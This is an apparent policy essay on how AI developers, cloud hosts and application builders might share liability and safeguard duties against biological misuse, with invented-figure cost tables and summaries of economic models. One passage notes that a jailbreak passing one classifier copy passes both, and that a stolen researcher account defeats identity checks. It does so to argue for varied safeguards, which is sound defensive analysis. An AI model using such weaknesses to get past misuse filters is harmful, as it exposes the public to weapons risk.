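Jack Solowey made a similar argument about financial law in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He argued that a registered securities firm using a general-purpose model is probably better placed than the model's developer to prevent violations. That seems right for a securities firm, which is regulated and supervises its own work, but it is less persuasive for an application that lets anyone with an email address sign up and holds no licence that a regulator could revoke.

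The party closest to the user may also be the attacker, or a reseller that doesn't want to know about misuse. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that for intentional misuse, the least-cost avoider may be the end user, who chooses to cause the harm. Criminal law should hold that person responsible, but the threat of punishment won't deter everyone, and punishment after a pandemic comes too late to prevent the harm. Curl and Rozenshtein also report that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the penalty, which is an argument for making other companies look for misuse.

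The best reply is to make an application builder's duties depend on the access it wants. A builder that only wants the filtered model would have few duties. One that wants the biology filter lifted for its customers would have to verify them, keep records linking each identifier to a person, and accept audits. Careless builders would then get the filtered model by default. This arrangement still depends on someone else to run the filter, so it can't justify leaving the whole duty with the company closest to the user.

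### Everyone should, as in cloud security

Cloud companies already split responsibility for computer security with their customers. Under the shared-responsibility model, the cloud company protects the data centres and the underlying software, while the customer secures its own data, passwords and settings. The split depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare server has to update the operating system, while one that buys a finished application usually doesn't.

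In biology, the argument is that each company controls a different safeguard and can run it most cheaply, and that several safeguards are better than one. The developer would write and repair the classifier, the host would install it and look for patterns, and the application builder would identify users. Reed and colleagues favour something similar for AI in regulated industries. They would keep the regulated user primarily responsible, but also hold suppliers responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

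The analogy to cloud security is weak because a company that leaves its cloud database open usually loses its own data and customers, while one that neglects a biology safeguard puts the public at risk and may lose nothing itself. It may also assume that someone else has covered the gap. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes what Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon", the point beyond a company's own contractual partners where it can see little of the supply chain and so can't easily check whether others are doing their part.

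Supporters of shared duties can answer that each duty should be specific. "AWS installs each repair within 48 hours" leaves much less room for excuses than "AWS and Anthropic are jointly responsible for safety". Sharing the cost of damage can cause a separate problem, as a small calculation shows.

### Two safeguards and one missing payment

In an example with invented figures, misuse of a model causes an expected loss of $50 million a year. The developer and the host can each add a safeguard that costs $5 million a year and stops 80% of the harmful requests that reach it. The safeguards fail independently, so the second also stops 80% of what gets past the first.

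| Safeguards | Expected loss ($ million) | Cost of safeguards ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| One | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Two | 2 | 10 | 12 |

Two safeguards are best for society. The second costs $5 million and reduces the loss by $8 million, a net gain of $3 million.

Suppose a court makes the companies pay for all the damage and splits the bill equally. If the developer has a safeguard and the host doesn't, each expects to pay half of $10 million, or $5 million. Adding a second safeguard would cost the host $5 million and cut its share of the damage to $1 million. The host would save only $4 million, so it doesn't add the safeguard, even though the developer would also save $4 million.

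*The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (Guttel and Leshem, 2014) studies this problem with two manufacturers whose product harms people only if both their parts are defective. It assumes strict liability, under which companies pay for harm however careful they were. Because each manufacturer's care also reduces what the other can expect to pay, both have too little reason to be careful. If the companies decide in turn, the first may be able to skip the precaution and leave the second to pay for it. In the example here, a developer that decided first could leave the host to pay.

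The problem can get worse with more companies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that companies that deploy AI and have to check its work will all check too little if each bears only part of the damage its failures cause.

### What would make the second company pay?

Dividing liability by relative fault gives the host more reason to add a safeguard. Colorado's 2026 law divides it this way between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). Guttel and Leshem measure fault by how likely each company's part is to fail. In the example, the host without a safeguard lets through 100% of harmful requests and the developer's safeguard lets through 20%, so the host would pay five-sixths of the $10 million, about $8.3 million. Adding its own safeguard would reduce the host's payment to $1 million,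 and the $7.3 million saving would now be enough for it to buy the safeguard. If the safeguard cost $7.5 million, however, the host would still refuse to buy it, even though it would be worth having.

Joint liability lets victims collect everything from either company, but the company that pays can usually recover the other's share afterwards. If both companies can pay and the final split is equal, the host still saves only $4 million. Joint liability matters more when one of them can't pay. If the host were a small company with no assets, the developer would face the whole $10 million and would have a reason to fund the host's safeguard itself, while the host would have even less reason to care. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 2000), a survey of the subject, concludes that joint liability deters better than separate liability in some cases and worse in others, depending on whether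 the defendants can pay.

A fixed minimum duty might instead require each company to have the 80% safeguard, and make a company without one pay for all the damage if the other complied. The host would then owe $10 million without the safeguard and nothing with it, so it would install the safeguard. Guttel and Leshem explain that the split of liability hardly matters under such a negligence rule, provided courts set the standard correctly. That would be hard for biology classifiers, because few judges could say what an adequate one looks like. Victims would also bear the remaining $2 million, since both companies would have complied.

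The law could also name a lead company and make it liable for everything. If the developer were the lead, it would save $8 million by getting the second safeguard installed, so it could pay the host $5 million to install it and still gain. This works if the developer can check that the safeguard is running. However, the host would have no liability of its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on Steven Shavell's economics of accident law, warns that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a party with no liability will tend to underinvest in doing so.

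| Rule | What the second safeguard saves the company deciding on it ($ million) | Does it pay the $5 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4 | No |
| Shares by relative fault | 7.3 | Yes |
| Joint liability, both solvent, equal final shares | 4 | No |
| Fixed minimum duty | 10 | Yes |
| Developer liable for everything | 8 | Yes, if it can get the host to install the safeguard |

Like the indemnities in usage contracts, all these rules weaken when the damage exceeds what a company owns. If the expected loss of $50 million comes from a 1% chance of a $5 billion disaster, a company with $500 million in assets expects to pay at most $5 million without any safeguard. Its own safeguard would reduce that to $1 million, saving the company $4 million, but would cost $5 million. The company therefore wouldn't buy even this first safeguard, which would cut society's expected loss by $40 million.

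Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that liability after the fact is inadequate on its own for frontier AI and in some respects counterproductive. Society relies heavily on developers to discover and understand its risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check in advance that developers are investigating and reducing those risks. The case for advance rules is especially strong in biology because the possible losses are so large.

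### When safeguards fail together

The calculation also assumed that the safeguards fail independently, but two text filters probably wouldn't. If the host runs a second copy of the developer's classifier, a jailbreak that gets past one copy gets past both, so spending the second $5 million leaves the expected loss at $10 million.

A second safeguard may not be worth buying even if it overlaps only partly with the first. If it stops only 25% of the harmful requests that get past the first, it reduces the loss from $10 million to $7.5 million. That saves $2.5 million, but the safeguard costs $5 million, so it would have to stop at least half of those requests to be worth buying. A fixed duty could force the host to buy it anyway, and the safeguard would probably block additional innocent research.

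A rule should require different kinds of safeguard instead of several versions of the same one. A cleverly worded prompt, for example, won't get someone past an identity check. But different safeguards can still share a weakness. Someone who steals a vaccine researcher's account passes the identity check, and a reviewer who sees the researcher's name on the questions may also think they look normal.

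Some safeguards work only if two companies both do their part. A repaired classifier on Bedrock, for example, needs both Anthropic and AWS. Guttel and Leshem find that strict liability shared according to relative fault can produce too much care in such cases, because each company takes extra precautions partly to shift blame to the other. In one of their examples, the total cost is 82 when both companies take precautions, but would be 80 if neither did. Too much care is a smaller worry than a pandemic, but here it could lead companies to block most virology questions just to look careful.

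### Formal models of developers and adapters

Economic models can also show how a rule for one company changes what another does. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it. They first agree how to split the revenue, then the developer invests, and then the specialist decides how much to add. Depending on its costs and revenue, the specialist may contribute, sell the model without improving it, or stay out of the market. This version does not include a regulator.

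Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, added one. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. In the simplest version, revenue rises with the product's final safety, and each company's costs rise with the square of what it contributes. If the companies split the revenue equally and the other constants are 1, their profits are:

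- Developer: ½ × final safety − (developer's contribution)²
- Specialist: ½ × final safety − (specialist's contribution)²

Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25 to safety, because any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final safety level is 0.50.

If the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing, because the specialist will have to provide all the safety itself. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it meets the minimum and stops there. The rule has made the product slightly less safe. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, and a minimum of 0.38 would reduce it by almost a quarter.

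| Minimum required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The last row is more surprising because minimums for both companies double the level of safety and also raise both profits. Without regulation, a promise to reach this outcome wouldn't have been credible, because once the developer had contributed 0.50, the specialist would have made more money by adding only 0.25.

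Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version there is always some weak minimum that backfires if it applies only to the specialist, as long as both companies receive part of the revenue. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire. When they simulated a version with both safety and performance, they found that weak minimums for the specialist alone backfired in many cases.

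Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different result with a model in which one developer supplies several competing companies. Accidents cost those companies money, and both they and the developer can reduce the risk by collecting more safety data. The developer invests first and then bargains over its fees. If it invests more, the companies invest less, but never by enough to reduce overall safety. A weak minimum safety standard for the companies' products has no effect. A stricter one increases investment, though a very strict one could drive companies out of the market.

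Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and lack of competition among adapters. Both models suggest that a developer left to the market may invest too little in safety, because it pays for the work while other companies get part of the benefit. In Tsoy's model, setting a safety minimum for the developer never reduces overall safety. A version that makes the developer liable for accidents gives similar results to the main one.

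Neither model fits biological misuse closely. Laufer and colleagues assume that safer products earn more, but a biology filter can drive away paying researchers. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice. Neither model includes a separate cloud host. The finding that regulation can backfire is still a useful warning about rules that apply only to application builders, since a developer might respond by doing less to make its model safe. It shouldn't count as a prediction that this would happen with Claude or GPT.

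### Privacy and competition

Several of these proposals would let developers or cloud companies see more of what their customers are doing. A drug company's questions can reveal which disease it is working on and which approach has failed, long before it applies for a patent. Javadi and colleagues warned that customers might refuse monitoring because their work is commercially sensitive, and the reaction to Bedrock's data-sharing rule in June 2026 proved them right.

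The company reading the text may also compete with its customers. Anthropic supplies application builders and sells applications of its own, so full access to builders' traffic could show it which products were worth copying. Contracts can forbid this, but customers would struggle to detect a breach. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that if government officials can order cloud companies to cut customers off, they could use that power against companies they dislike for reasons unrelated to safety.

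These objections are strongest against sharing full text by default. A developer could receive only the category and severity of an alert, as OpenAI plans, and ask for the text when the customer's explanation doesn't make sense. An independent reviewer could read the disputed cases so that competitors don't have to. Both approaches would be slower and would miss some misuse that a reviewer with all the text might catch. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for ordinary models, but harder to accept for a model that could substantially help someone build a weapon.

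Duties on hosts could also favour the largest companies. A compliance team that costs $3 million a year would be a negligible expense for AWS but could ruin a small host with $10 million in revenue. Exempting small hosts would avoid this, but Curl and Rozenshtein warn that rules binding only established companies may push activity to less scrupulous ones. It would be better to base the exemption on the model's capabilities than on the host's size. A small host serving a weak open model would have few duties, while one serving a model as capable in biology as Fable would have the same duties as AWS, even if it then couldn't afford to offer the model.
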